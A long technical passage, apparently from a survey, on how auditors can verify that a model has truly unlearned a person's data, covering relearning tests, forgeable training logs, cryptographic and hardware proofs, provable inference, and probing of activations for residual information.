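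A low score isn't evidence of deletion either. Suppose the company lowers b_fox by a million and changes nothing else. The original and altered networks then have the same features, so the difference in the formula is zero and the restoration does nothing. The classifier still never answers "fox", and the test result indicates deletion, although every representation of a fox is intact. EU-K's perfect score may have a similar cause if the layers it resets come after the ones that Jang and colleagues changed.

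Because the test doesn't require retraining, it is still a cheap way for a developer to find where a method has changed the network.

### When recovery fails

A failed attempt at relearning rules out only that attempt, as with a failed attack on outputs. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) compared three kinds of relearning on TOFU and found that some models seemed robust when the attacker had only retained data but relearned most of the forgotten content when the attacker also had the forget set. Under one rule for updating the weights, no model recovered anything, including the retrained one, and another rule ruined every model, so neither result is evidence about unlearning. *DETER* (2026), which tries to make models resistant during pretraining, notes that stronger training settings can greatly reduce the resistance that earlier studies reported. A certificate that forgotten knowledge is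 hard to recover would have to cover every attempt within a stated budget, not only the ones a tester tried.

Testers can at least check that their attack works by trying it on a model that certainly contains the facts, such as Deeb and Roger's model with the hidden birthdays. If training on T can't recover facts from that model, its failure on another model is little evidence that the facts are gone. Deeb and Roger's test could still miss facts that a method hides one by one, in different parts of the network, because recovering the facts in T would then not recover those in V.

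A model's test score can also rise without the model recovering any knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46 per cent of WMDP's biology questions right. An unlearned model that goes from 26 to 46 per cent after a little training may have learned a test-taking strategy rather than recovered any biology. When O'Brien and colleagues attacked the activations of their filtered models, scores rose on multiple-choice questions but not when the models had to judge each answer separately, which suggests the same explanation. Most of the recoveries that Che and colleagues report go well beyond 46 per cent, so choosing the longest answer can't fully explain them.

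The design with T and V also requires facts that are independent of each other, so it doesn't work for skills. Training a model on half of a set of programming problems also teaches it to solve the other half. For skills, the only fair comparison is with a model that never had them. The same problem applies to Anna's photographs, because 100 pictures of her dog help a classifier recognise the dog in the other 100. Only arbitrary details, such as the "cat" label on her dog in its costume, are independent enough to test this way, and she probably has too few of them for a reliable result.

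## The view that only the deletion procedure can be verified

Tests of outputs, activations and relearning speed all examine the finished model. On a fifth view, nobody can show from the finished model that the company left out Anna's photographs, so the company should instead prove how it made the model. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2022) conclude in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that an auditor can check only the claim that the company used a particular algorithm, designed to allow outside scrutiny.

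### Different data, same weights

In the simplest case, suppose Anna and her brother both uploaded the same picture, and the company trained on only one copy. The weights are the same whichever copy it used, so they can't show whether Anna's was in the training data. The model's outputs and activations depend only on the weights and the query, so they can't show it either.

Thudi and colleagues extend this argument to datasets that have no records in common. A network learns in steps. At each step, the company takes a batch of photographs, works out the average change that would reduce the error on them, and applies it to the weights. A training log lists the weights w and the batch x at every step:

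(w₀, x₀), (w₁, x₁), (w₂, x₂), …

An auditor checks the log by repeating the steps. If g(w, x) stands for the weights after training w on batch x, the log is valid when

distance(wᵢ₊₁, g(wᵢ, xᵢ)) ≤ t for every step i

The tolerance t allows for rounding, which can differ between machines. A dataset D′ "forges" D if, for every exact log on D, there is a log that has the same weights at every step, uses only batches from D′, and is valid within t.

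Suppose D and D′ are independent samples from the same population, divided into batches of b photographs. D′ has n batches, and there are α possible logs on D with at most m steps each. Let σ² be the largest variance, at any weights in those logs, of the change that a single photograph would cause, and let v = σ²/(bt²). Thudi and colleagues prove that D′ forges D within a tolerance of 2t with probability at least

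[(1 − v)(1 − vⁿ)]^(mα)

The proof relies on averaging. The change from a batch has variance σ²/b, so large batches from the same population move the weights by nearly the same amount, no matter who took the photographs. As b grows, v approaches zero and the probability approaches one.

For realistic batches, the formula guarantees very little. If σ is a hundred times t, it guarantees a probability of 99 per cent for even a single log of 1,000 steps only when batches contain about a billion photographs. But the formula is only a lower bound. In experiments with a small network for handwritten digits, Thudi and colleagues matched individual steps to within about a millionth using batches of 1,000. They also prove that for any tolerance above zero, some finite datasets can be forged by datasets that share no records with them. This rules out a general method for using logs or weights to prove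 that a record was absent from training, though it doesn't show that anyone could forge a log for the company's own 100,000 photographs.

### Provenance and residual information

The theorem is about provenance, meaning which records the company trained on, not about what information from them remains in the model. If a batch of strangers' photographs would have changed the weights in exactly the same way as a batch containing Anna's, the classifier learned nothing from hers that it couldn't have learned from theirs. Thudi and colleagues suggest that a forgeable training run is a very average one, which may leak less about specific records.

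A forged log also doesn't invalidate a comparison with retraining. Suppose the company's classifier still labels Anna's dog in the cat costume "cat", which retrained classifiers rarely do, and the company produces a valid log that omits the picture. The log shows that some sequence of batches could have produced these weights, but the label is much more likely if the classifier trained on the picture.

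Thudi and colleagues go further, arguing that forging makes approximate unlearning ill-defined because a company could leave its weights unchanged and still say that training without the record could have produced them. This is a good objection to any definition that requires only that the weights be reachable without the record. An (ε, δ) certificate, however, depends on how often a fixed algorithm reaches them. Thudi and colleagues reply that a company could choose its batches from D′ so that the distributions match too. But the company would then be comparing its model with a different retraining algorithm from the one in the definition. They accept that certified methods give rigorous guarantees, but add that someone still has to verify that the company ran the certified algorithm.

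Provenance matters most when using the data was itself the offence. If an authority orders a company to stop using unlawfully collected photographs, it will want to know whether the company trained its next model on them, and the theorem implies that no one can prove from the weights that it didn't. The EDPB's test for anonymity doesn't depend on provenance in the same way, because it concerns how likely it is that someone could obtain personal data from the model.

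### Dishonest providers

In *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) ask whether a dishonest provider could pass existing checks while keeping what it had promised to remove. They divide the checks into two types. In backdoor verification, users plant marked records before training, ask the provider to delete them, and test whether the model still reacts to the marks. In reproducing verification, the provider hands over a log of the retraining and a verifier repeats the steps.

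They found that a provider can satisfy both types and still preserve information from the deleted records. Zhang and colleagues consider the earlier forging experiments unrealistic, but they prove that their own result holds even when the verifier tolerates no numerical error, so more precise arithmetic doesn't solve the problem.

This is more worrying for Anna than the forgeability theorem, because here the information does remain. A valid log shows that every step is correct and that no batch contains her photographs, but they may still have influenced the choices the company made while retraining. Alkhatib and colleagues treat forged records as a reason to certify outputs instead, while supporters of procedural verification want stronger proofs.

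### Sharding with saved checkpoints

A company can make its deletions easier to check by planning for them during training. SISA, the sharded method, also divides each shard into slices and saves the weights as it goes. Suppose the company has twenty shards of 5,000 photographs, each with five slices of 1,000:

1. It trains a sub-model on the first slice and saves the weights, continues on the first two slices and saves them again, and so on until it has used all five.
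2. It records which photographs are in which slice, and which saved weights depend on them.
3. Anna withdraws her photographs, which are all in the fourth slice of one shard. The company deletes them, along with the weights saved after the fourth and fifth slices.
4. It reloads the weights saved after the third slice and repeats the last two stages without her photographs.
5. It combines the new sub-model with the other nineteen.

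Anna's photographs were not used to train the other nineteen sub-models or the weights the company reloaded, so this is exact unlearning. In *Proof of Unlearning*, Weng, Yao and colleagues (2022) cite speed-ups of 2.45 to 4.63 times over retraining from scratch.

An auditor with the data and the saved weights could repeat the last three steps. Most companies would be reluctant to share the data and weights, and Zhang and colleagues showed that a dishonest provider can pass this kind of check.

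### Cryptographic proofs of training and unlearning

Cryptography offers a way to prove that a computation was correct without revealing the data or the weights. Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, use it as follows:

1. The company gives every record a unique identifier and publishes commitments to its dataset and weights. These are short fingerprints, computed so that nobody can feasibly find different data with the same fingerprint.
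2. It publishes a proof that the committed weights result from running an agreed training algorithm on the committed dataset.
3. After Anna's request, it proves that the new weights result from an agreed unlearning algorithm.
4. It proves to Anna that her records are not in the new dataset.

The company has to supply further proofs whenever it updates the model, because otherwise it could put Anna's records back. She must check all of them or trust an auditor to do so. Even then, the proofs don't cover a copy of her photograph with a different identifier. Eisenhofer and colleagues leave this problem aside because such a copy is hard to distinguish from one that another user honestly uploaded.

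Protection against a dishonest provider also depends on what the parties agreed. If the agreed algorithm lets the company decide which photographs go into which batch, the company could still carry out the kind of deception that Zhang and colleagues describe, even with a correct proof of every calculation. The proof would have to cover those decisions too, for example by showing that they were derived from a random number the company can't influence. Thudi and colleagues add that verified computation alone is not enough, and that auditors may also need restrictions on where the data come from.

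Eisenhofer and colleagues measured the overhead on very small models. All the examples in this table use 100 training records with ten features each, and the unlearning examples remove ten of those records.

| What the company proves | Model | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Linear regression | 4 min 32 s | 1 min 36 s |
| Unlearning by retraining | Linear regression | 4 min 58 s | 1 min 48 s |
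| Unlearning by subtracting the records' updates | Linear regression | 2 min 18 s | 49 s |
| Unlearning by gradient ascent | Linear regression | 53 s | 20 s |
| Training | Network with two hidden neurons | 9 min 50 s | 3 min 34 s |
| Training | Network with four hidden neurons | 24 min 16 s | 6 min 42 s |

Proving that a record is absent takes less than a second. Nearly all the time goes into proving the training and unlearning, and it grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. The largest real dataset tested had 554 records, and proving the training of a linear regression on it took 13 minutes 36 seconds.

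Later work has broadened the method. *zkUnlearner* (2025) introduces a framework that resists forging and handles deletions at several levels of detail. *ZK-APEX* (2025) applies such proofs to approximate unlearning of personalised models.

### Trusted hardware

Weng and colleagues chose an approach that takes less computation. They run SISA inside an enclave, an area of memory on an Intel processor that the rest of the computer can't tamper with. The processor signs a statement of which program ran in the enclave and what it produced, and anyone can check the signature.

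The enclave keeps a compact list of fingerprints of the training records and signs each sub-model it trains. When Anna withdraws her photographs, it removes their fingerprints, invalidates the saved weights that depend on the photographs, and retrains. It can also sign individual predictions, so she can check that they come from the new model.

Weng and colleagues tested this on one shard of 56,073 shopping records, with a two-layer network of about 77,000 weights. The extra records took up about 3 MB. The list of fingerprints is approximate, and in their main configuration an absent record wrongly appears as present about 0.3 per cent of the time.

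This network is far larger than the ones in the cryptographic experiments, but still tiny by current standards. The widely used version of the enclave left only about 94 MB of memory for applications. Weng and colleagues leave graphics processors, which large networks need, to future work. Anna also has to trust the manufacturer, and the guarantee doesn't cover attacks that steal the enclave's secret keys through side channels.

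Zhou and colleagues, whose own test compares activations, object that ordinary model services would have difficulty meeting the requirements of procedure-based verification. The figures support this objection, at least for deep networks.

### Proving which model answers

A company could prove that it had retrained one model and then answer queries with another. Weng and colleagues' signed predictions address this for small networks, but most verification methods assume that it doesn't happen. Zhang and colleagues assume that a verifier can match the deployed model to the one in the proof, since otherwise checking the log would be pointless. Zhou and colleagues' test also does not check whether the two models match.

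There has been much more progress on this problem than on proofs of unlearning. In the method that Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes, a provider commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it. The system, FlashProve, was tested on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight language model with 400 billion weights. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives these figures:

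| Quantity | Reported figure |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights, once per model | 39 minutes |
| Speed of proving on one H100 graphics processor | 110 tokens per second |
| Size of the proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
| Time to check that proof on 24 processor threads | 17 seconds |
| Computation compared with ordinary use, per graphics processor | About 72 times |
| The same at the heaviest load tested | About 94 times |

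An earlier system, VerInf, took about 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model and produced a 93.6 GB proof, according to 凤凰网's *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (2026), a Chinese news report. The two systems ran on different hardware, so their times aren't directly comparable.

FlashProve is still a prototype. The researchers proved the protocol's soundness in Lean, a proof-checking language, but Pogorelec reports that they don't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match.

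Proving every answer would take 72 times the usual computation, which is impractical for most services. Spot checks would be practical, because proving one answer in a thousand would add only about 7 per cent. If the company used the old weights for 1 per cent of its answers, 300 randomly chosen checks would have a 95 per cent chance of exposing it. This only works if the company has to send each answer before it learns whether anyone will check it.

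Some alternatives avoid cryptographic proofs. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) proposes rerunning the same queries on a verifier's machines, and shows how to predict the rounding of graphics processors so that the results match exactly. Those machines need a copy of the weights. Anthropic is studying how to serve large models inside trusted hardware, and describes this work as early.

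A proof of unlearning could end with a commitment to the new weights, and a proof of inference could start from the same commitment. Together they would let Anna trace the answer on her screen back to the dataset without her photographs. For large models, the proof of unlearning is missing. FlashProve handled a model about five million times the size of the one that Weng and colleagues retrained in their enclave. The two proofs also wouldn't show that the company had destroyed its old weights, which an employee or a thief could still use.

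### What a perfect record would certify

Even if the whole chain existed, its value to Anna would depend on which procedure the company had run. In Eisenhofer and colleagues' experiments, gradient ascent took less than a fifth as long to prove as retraining. But Deeb and Roger's relearning test recovered most of what a method of this kind had supposedly removed from Llama 3, and proving that the company had run the method wouldn't change that. If companies may choose which algorithm to prove, the shorter proving time gives them a financial reason to choose a weak one.

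Subtracting the updates made from Anna's photographs leaves some of the photographs' influence in place, although it sounds more thorough than gradient ascent and also takes less computation to prove than retraining. Each update changed the weights from which later training continued, so her photographs also influenced updates computed from other people's, and the subtraction doesn't undo that influence.

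A proof of true retraining, by contrast, shows that the company started from random weights, used only the retain set and had no control over the random choices. Its model is then one draw from the retrained reference, so by definition it holds no residual information, and no probe or relearning test could overturn that conclusion.

However, the proof must also cover any pretrained feature extractor and any labels the old classifier supplied, since either could carry the influence of Anna's photographs into the new model. The proof also covers only the records the company listed for removal, which matters for the fox request.

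For a certified algorithm such as noisy fine-tuning, a proof of execution would show that the (ε, δ) bound applies to the procedure that produced the deployed weights. If the algorithm has no such bound, an auditor would still have to test the model, even with a complete and accurate record of what the company did.

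## When information in activations counts as left behind

An auditor who tests a finished classifier will usually find the forgotten class in its activations, even if the company retrained from scratch. Whether this counts against the company depends on what people mean when they say that activations contain something. They may mean any of three things:

- The information is readable: a decoder, such as a linear probe, can extract it.
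- The model uses it: its answers would change if the information were missing.
- It is left behind: it is there because the model trained on the forget set.

Information in the activations is residual only if it is left behind from training on the data to be forgotten. If the company lowers b_fox by a million, foxes can still be read from the activations and what the network learned from fox photographs is left behind, even though the classifier no longer uses it to answer "fox". In a network retrained without foxes, the features that separate dogs from cats may also make foxes readable. The network uses those features, but it didn't learn them from fox photographs, so they are not residual information.

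### Why a readable class is weak evidence

A network computes its activations from its input. If the auditor feeds it a photograph of a fox, the fox is already in the pixels, and it would be strange if no trace of it reached the next layer. The data processing inequality makes this precise. For any label T, input X and function c,

I(T; X) ≥ I(T; c(X))

Processing a photograph can lose information about whether it shows a fox but can't add any, so the network's activations hold at most as much of that information as the photograph does, whatever data the network was trained on.

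Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues applied the inequality to BERT, an early language model, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). As long as different sentences produce different activations, BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself. The researchers concluded that probing for such properties may not be well founded until someone defines how easy information is to extract.

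For the same reason, mutual information is a poor measure of whether a network has forgotten a class. The activations of both the unlearned and the retrained network contain nearly everything the pixels reveal about foxes, no matter how badly the unlearning went.

Researchers have long compared a probe's score on a trained network with its score on a network with random weights, which shows how much of the score comes from the input and the network's structure alone. This baseline is too low for unlearning, because a network trained only on dogs and cats may beat it by learning features that also help recognise foxes. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* attributes the retrained network's probe score of 77.35 per cent to such transferable features.

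### Control tasks

A probe can also learn the answer by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much. Their probes read parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, another early language model. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. There is no pattern in these tags, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. They call the difference between the two scores selectivity:

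selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the random tags

A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on parts of speech and 71.2 per cent on the random tags, so its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 neurons to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy on parts of speech. Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity, which supports using small probe training sets in unlearning audits.

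The correction can change a ranking. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but probes on the second layer were 5.4 points more selective. The correction could also change a ranking of unlearning methods by probe accuracy.

Pimentel and colleagues criticise control tasks because they see no real difference between a probe learning a task and the activations encoding it. They recommend using the most accurate probe available. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own probe scored 74.48 per cent on random tags. That score would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. A random tag depends only on the word, which the activations identify, so the control score partly reflects the activations as well as the probe. Selectivity is still a standard check,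 and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents it as one.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to test whether its probes succeed merely by recognising each activation's position in a chain of reasoning. The control shuffles the true labels among activations from the same position, and all 50 probes in the main results outperformed it. An unlearning auditor could use a similar control. If Anna took her photographs with an old phone, a probe might separate them from other people's by their grain. Shuffling the labels "forget" and "retain" among photographs from similar phones would show how much of the probe's score comes from the phone.

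None of these controls shows which training data led the network to distinguish foxes. Even a perfectly selective probe may detect foxes just as easily in the activations of a network that was never trained on them.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, provide the missing definition of how easy information is to extract. They start from intercepted messages in code. In principle the messages reveal the opponent's plans, so the mutual information is high, but nobody who lacks the key can use it. They therefore choose a family V of predictors that the reader is allowed to use, such as all linear classifiers, and define

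H_V(Y | Z) = lowest average of −log f(z)(y) over all predictors f in V

I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y | nothing) − H_V(Y | Z)

where f(z)(y) is the probability that f gives to the correct label y after seeing z. If V contains every possible function, I_V is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller V, computation can increase it, as decryption does. This doesn't contradict the data processing inequality because, as *Data Checklist* (2024) explains, the computation only makes existing information more usable.

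Training has the same effect, so two networks with equal mutual information about foxes can differ in usable information. Suppose half the test photographs show foxes, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty per photograph. The best linear classifier reduces this to 0.2 bits using the unlearned network's activations and to 0.5 bits using the retrained network's. The usable information is then 0.8 bits in the unlearned network and 0.5 bits in the retrained one. The extra 0.3 bits in the unlearned network may be residual information.

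Subtraction can miss information left behind, because the two networks might make different foxes easy to recognise. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses a conditional version of usable information, which measures what one variable offers beyond another. An auditor could use it to measure how much the unlearned network's activations add to what the retrained network's already provide. This amount won't be zero even after perfect unlearning, since a second retrained network would also add something. The auditor would need that second network to know how much to expect.

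Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information. Xu and colleagues bound the error of an estimate from N samples. For typical families the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many photographs. But the result applies only to readers limited to V, and a thief may have a better decoder. The Information Difference Index is in effect an estimate of usable information, although *Erase at the Core* (2026) describes it as a measure of residual mutual information.

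### Testing whether the model relies on a feature

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT uses the properties that probes find in it. Their method removes a property from the activations and then checks whether the model gets worse at its job:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations.
2. Remove the directions that the classifier relies on.
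3. Repeat until no linear classifier does noticeably better than always guessing the commonest answer.
4. Pass the cleaned activations to the rest of the model and measure its accuracy.
5. For comparison, remove the same number of random directions.

BERT's accuracy at predicting words was about 94 per cent before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the commonest answer | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
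|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.34% | 31.76% | 61.92% | 89.65% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.53% | 86.09% | 83.14% | 92.56% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.12% | 59.25% | 94.21% | 93.75% |
| End of a phrase | 83.09% | 58.51% | 94.32% | 93.86% |

A probe easily finds where phrases start and end, but Elazar and colleagues found that removing this information didn't hurt BERT's predictions. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy had practically no correlation with the property's importance to those predictions. When they hid the words that BERT had to predict, as in its original training, removing phrase boundaries reduced performance by 0.8 to 1.5 points, so whether the information matters depends somewhat on the task. Their method also removes only what linear classifiers can find.

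For unlearning, this kind of test shows whether a class still affects the answers, but not where the information came from. Removing the directions that separate foxes might damage a retrained network's recognition of dogs, although nothing in that network came from a fox photograph. After the company lowers b_fox, the test would show that the fox directions hardly affect the answers, even though they are left behind.

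Information that a model doesn't use today may matter after an update. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?*, consider two networks that give identical predictions from different representations. Someone updates only the two heads, with one training step on one example x_i. The prediction for another example x_j then changes by

−η (h(x_j) · h(x_i)) g_i

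where η is the size of the step and g_i is the slope of the loss, which is the same for both networks because their predictions were the same. If the two networks disagree about how similar x_i and x_j are, their predictions now differ. Agreement survives every such step only if the two networks have the same table of similarities between examples.

This is a good reason to care about mismatched representations, but doubling every number in h(x) and halving the head's weights would also change how the network responds to the step. So the result is about future behaviour and doesn't show what the forget set contributed.

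### A class and a telephone number

Suppose the company also trains a language model on its users' messages, and one of Anna's messages contains her ten-digit telephone number. The company deletes the message and runs an unlearning algorithm. An auditor then enters "Anna's telephone number is" and records the activations at the last word.

The prompt doesn't contain the number, so any information about it must come from the weights. If N is the number, x the prompt and w the weights, the data processing inequality gives

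I(N; h(x; w)) ≤ I(N; w)

If Anna's number is random and appears nowhere in the retain set, a retrained model cannot learn it from other people's messages, so the right-hand side is zero. A readable number is therefore strong evidence of residual information. A readable fox is weak evidence, because a network can learn most of what it needs to recognise a fox from other photographs.

The auditor still has to make sure that the probe doesn't supply the answer. A probe trained on Anna's number would memorise it, as Hewitt and Liang's probes memorised random tags. To avoid this, the auditor can train the probe on half of the deleted numbers and test it on the rest, a method adapted from Deeb and Roger's relearning test. Suppose the test half contains 100 people and the probe guesses the last digit of each number. It should get about ten right by luck. The chance of it getting 30 right by luck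 is below one in a million. The auditor doesn't need a retrained model for this calculation.

The auditor needs to know that the number appears nowhere else in the data. A friend of Anna's may have mentioned it in a message that stays in the retain set, and a retrained model might then learn it too. Area codes are partly predictable from an address, so the last digits are a better test than the first. Most deleted data are harder to predict from the retained data than a fox but easier than a telephone number. Among Anna's photographs, the "cat" label on her dog in its costume is the hardest to predict.

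### How retrained models differ

To set a less arbitrary standard, the auditor needs retrained models for comparison, and these differ from one another. Changing the random seed changes the features a network learns, and Ribero and colleagues found that changing the batch size is enough for a sensitive two-sample test to detect a difference.

Dolgova and colleagues therefore compare sets of 20 retrained models with sets of 20 unlearned ones. They extract the main patterns in each model's activations and group similar patterns from the retrained models into features. For each feature t, they find its best correlation ρ_t with any pattern in the unlearned models, and compute a penalty

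d_t = √(1 − min(1, ρ_t/γ)²)

where γ is the correlation that counts as a match. Averaging the penalties, with more weight on strong features, shows how much of the retrained solution is missing from the unlearned models. Swapping the two sets shows how much the unlearned models have that the retrained ones lack.

Extra features could be residual information, while missing features mostly indicate damage. Dolgova and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods by removing 20 of CIFAR-100's classes from a vision transformer. They then froze the networks and trained new heads to recognise flowers. Retrained networks reached 90.29 per cent accuracy. Random labelling, which was missing the most features, reached 75.46 per cent. Influence unlearning was missing the fewest and reached 89.69 per cent, but it still labelled every photograph in the forget set correctly. A method can evidently score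 very well on missing features by leaving the original network almost unchanged.

However, a missing feature can also be a trace of the forget set. Dolgova and colleagues construct a dataset in which one simple pattern predicts the label everywhere. A second pattern predicts the label in the retain set but predicts the opposite label in the forget set, so the two effects cancel. A model trained on all the data never learns the second pattern, while a retrained model comes to rely on it. If the unlearned model lacks the pattern, the forget set is still influencing it. Someone who knew the retain set could infer that the company had deleted data that cancelled the pattern. The forget set can be arbitrarily small, but only because Dolgova and colleagues make the second pattern much stronger in the forgotten examples.

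### When the order of training matters

Language models also differ because developers train them in stages. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, by four Princeton researchers, shows that the order of these stages affects what unlearning does. It considers "local" methods, which use only gradients computed on the forget set, and assumes they have no information about the order of the stages.

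The proof uses linear models. One trains on dataset A and then B, the other on B and then A, and each stage keeps the weights near where the previous stage left them. The two models end up with slightly different weights. Both then unlearn the same k examples by gradient ascent, which at every step changes the weights θ by

(2η/k) Xᵀ(Xθ − y)

where X contains the forgotten inputs and y their labels. Both models use the same y, so it cancels when we subtract one model's step from the other's. The difference Δ between their weights therefore develops as

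Δ after t steps = (I + (2η/k) XᵀX)ᵗ · Δ at the start

No part of this difference shrinks, and the part along the forgotten inputs grows exponentially. If that part grows by 1 per cent per step, it is 2.7 times as large after 100 steps. The researchers prove that the models' predictions on new data also diverge exponentially, so the two models can't both stay close to a single retrained model.

Gradient ascent over many steps still fails if each model is compared with its own reference, retrained in the same order without the forget set, because the two references are a fixed distance apart while the unlearned models keep diverging. The theorem doesn't settle whether gradient ascent also fails over a few steps. In practice, developers stop early because prolonged gradient ascent ruins a model.

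The researchers therefore ran short experiments on five Llama and Qwen models with between one and fourteen billion weights. They trained each model further in four stages, on following instructions, recalling facts about TOFU's fictitious authors, doing school mathematics, and refusing unsafe requests. The refusal stage came first, second, third or last. They then used three local methods to unlearn the refusals.

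The order of training strongly affected unlearning. With gradient ascent on the eight-billion-weight Llama model, the average log probability of a refusal fell by 14.9 when the model had learned the refusals first and by 2.9 when it had learned them last. Unlearning was slowest for refusals learned last in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method. In the largest Qwen model, gradient ascent made refusals more likely when the model had learned them last. In two of the models, the effect of unlearning on mathematics scores varied by more than 20 percentage points between orders.

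The experiments compare the unlearned models with one another rather than with retrained ones, so they don't show how far any of them was from the target. They do show that a mismatch with one retrained model may come from the order of training rather than from retained data. But the order can also affect how much a model retains. A model that still refuses almost as often as before has kept much of what it should have forgotten, whatever the reason.

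The Princeton researchers conclude that an algorithm can have at most two of three properties: it works without knowing the training history, it uses only the forget set, and it matches retraining. Their theorem doesn't cover methods that use the retain set, methods that plan for deletion during training, or certified unlearning. Ribero therefore goes further than the theorem supports in writing that a model can never perfectly forget by adjusting its current settings and keeps a permanent footprint of the deleted data.

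### Making the comparison fairer

It is better to keep comparing an unlearned model's activations with a retrained model's, while removing as many other causes of mismatch as possible, than to drop the comparison, as some researchers would. *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (2026) compared activations layer by layer and concluded that successful unlearning doesn't have to reproduce the internal changes that retraining causes. That conclusion depends on judging success by something other than the activations.

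*Erased, but Not Gone* uses a population of retrained models to allow for chance. Including models with different batch sizes, training lengths and orders would reduce false alarms further, but a model with residual information could then more easily fall within the wider range.

A comparison model with the same history would be more informative. The company could train a second model with the same settings and data order, leaving out only the forget set, and then run the same unlearning algorithm on both models. Damage from the algorithm would then appear in both. Sekhari and colleagues' definition of certified unlearning uses a similar reference. Repeating the comparison with several seeds would show how much of the remaining difference is due to chance. This would usually cost too much for a large language model.

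Relative tests, such as Google's three-sample test, allow for harmless variation but don't show what makes up the remaining distance. Dolgova and colleagues examined this more directly by intervening on networks unlearned with SalUn. They removed the extra features and restored the missing ones, then trained new heads on the retain set and half of the forget set. Accuracy on the forget set moved much closer to that of retrained networks. Removing the extra features and adding random ones also narrowed the gap, but by less, which suggests that the extra features accounted for some of it.

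The most reliable approach is to test for information that only the forget set could supply, such as the last digits of telephone numbers. The result expected by chance is then the same for every seed, batch size and training order. The company could prepare for such tests by adding random codes to some records before training. A dishonest provider might remove only the codes, so this works best if the provider doesn't know which records have them.

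### What evidence would settle the question

Suppose the probe identifies the last digit of 30 of the 100 deleted numbers. Supporters of certified weights would say this refutes the company's certificate. If the certificate holds with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, a result with a chance below one in a million for retrained models has a chance of at most about 13 in a million for unlearned ones. But no failed probe would convince these supporters that the numbers are gone, because they want a proof of that.

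Supporters of output tests would regard the probe's result as harmless if no query makes the model reveal a number and the company keeps the weights private. They would change their minds if the model recited Anna's number in even one conversation, or if there were evidence that its answers taken together reveal the digits.

For people who want to verify representations, the 30 digits are already decisive evidence. In the fox case, they should also require that more than one type of probe do better on the unlearned network than on a population of networks retrained with the same history. Supporters of recovery tests would accept the digits as a warning but would measure how much training is needed to recover the whole numbers. They would be satisfied if recovery took as much data and computation as teaching the numbers to a model that had never encountered them.

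People who trust only the deletion procedure would agree that finding the digits with the probe shows the deletion failed. If the probe had found nothing, they would still want proof that the company retrained without Anna's message, because a different probe might find something next year.

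## What a certificate for internal states would have to show

A certificate on the weights also covers the activations. For a larger network without one, the company would have to certify the activations directly.

### Six things to specify

Suppose the company wants to certify that its classifier's activations reveal no more about foxes than those of a retrained network. It would have to specify the following:

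1. The file, the layers and the inputs. A company can round or convert its weights after an audit, so the certificate has to apply to one exact file. The layers matter because a gap can be small near the input and large near the head, as it was on Mirage's chest X-rays. The kind of photograph matters too. When Zhao and colleagues certify a model's scores, the company has to choose the inputs before anyone inspects the new weights, and the guarantee doesn't extend to other inputs.
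2. The reference and the tolerance. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* defines equivalence as an average difference in predictions of at most ε. A certificate needs a number for ε and a reason for choosing it. The natural yardstick is how much retrained networks differ from one another. With a smaller tolerance, retraining itself would fail, and with a much larger one, residual information could pass unnoticed.
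3. The observers. A guarantee against linear probes doesn't cover someone who trains a neural network to read the same activations. The certificate should also limit how many labelled photographs the observer has, since a probe with thousands of examples can find foxes even in a retrained network.
4. The error rates. Any test on a sample will sometimes pass a bad model. Suppose it passes a barely unacceptable one 5 per cent of the time. If the company tries 20 such models independently and submits one that passes, it has a 64 per cent chance of finding one (1 − 0.95²⁰).
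5. The changes that the certificate survives. Training on ten texts from the retain set restored most of the biology knowledge that RMU had suppressed. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, note that storing the weights with fewer bits, a common form of compression, also frequently reverses apparent forgetting. The next deletion request changes both the weights and the reference.
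6. The link to the deployed model. Without one, the company could certify one file and run another.

### Linear concept erasure

The closest thing to a proof about activations comes from research on removing concepts such as gender from a model's representations. A linear probe gives each representation h a score, w · h + b. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that no linear probe can achieve a lower average loss than a constant predictor, which gives the same answer for every h, if and only if every class has the same mean representation. The result holds for any convex loss, such as the log loss that researchers use to train most probes.

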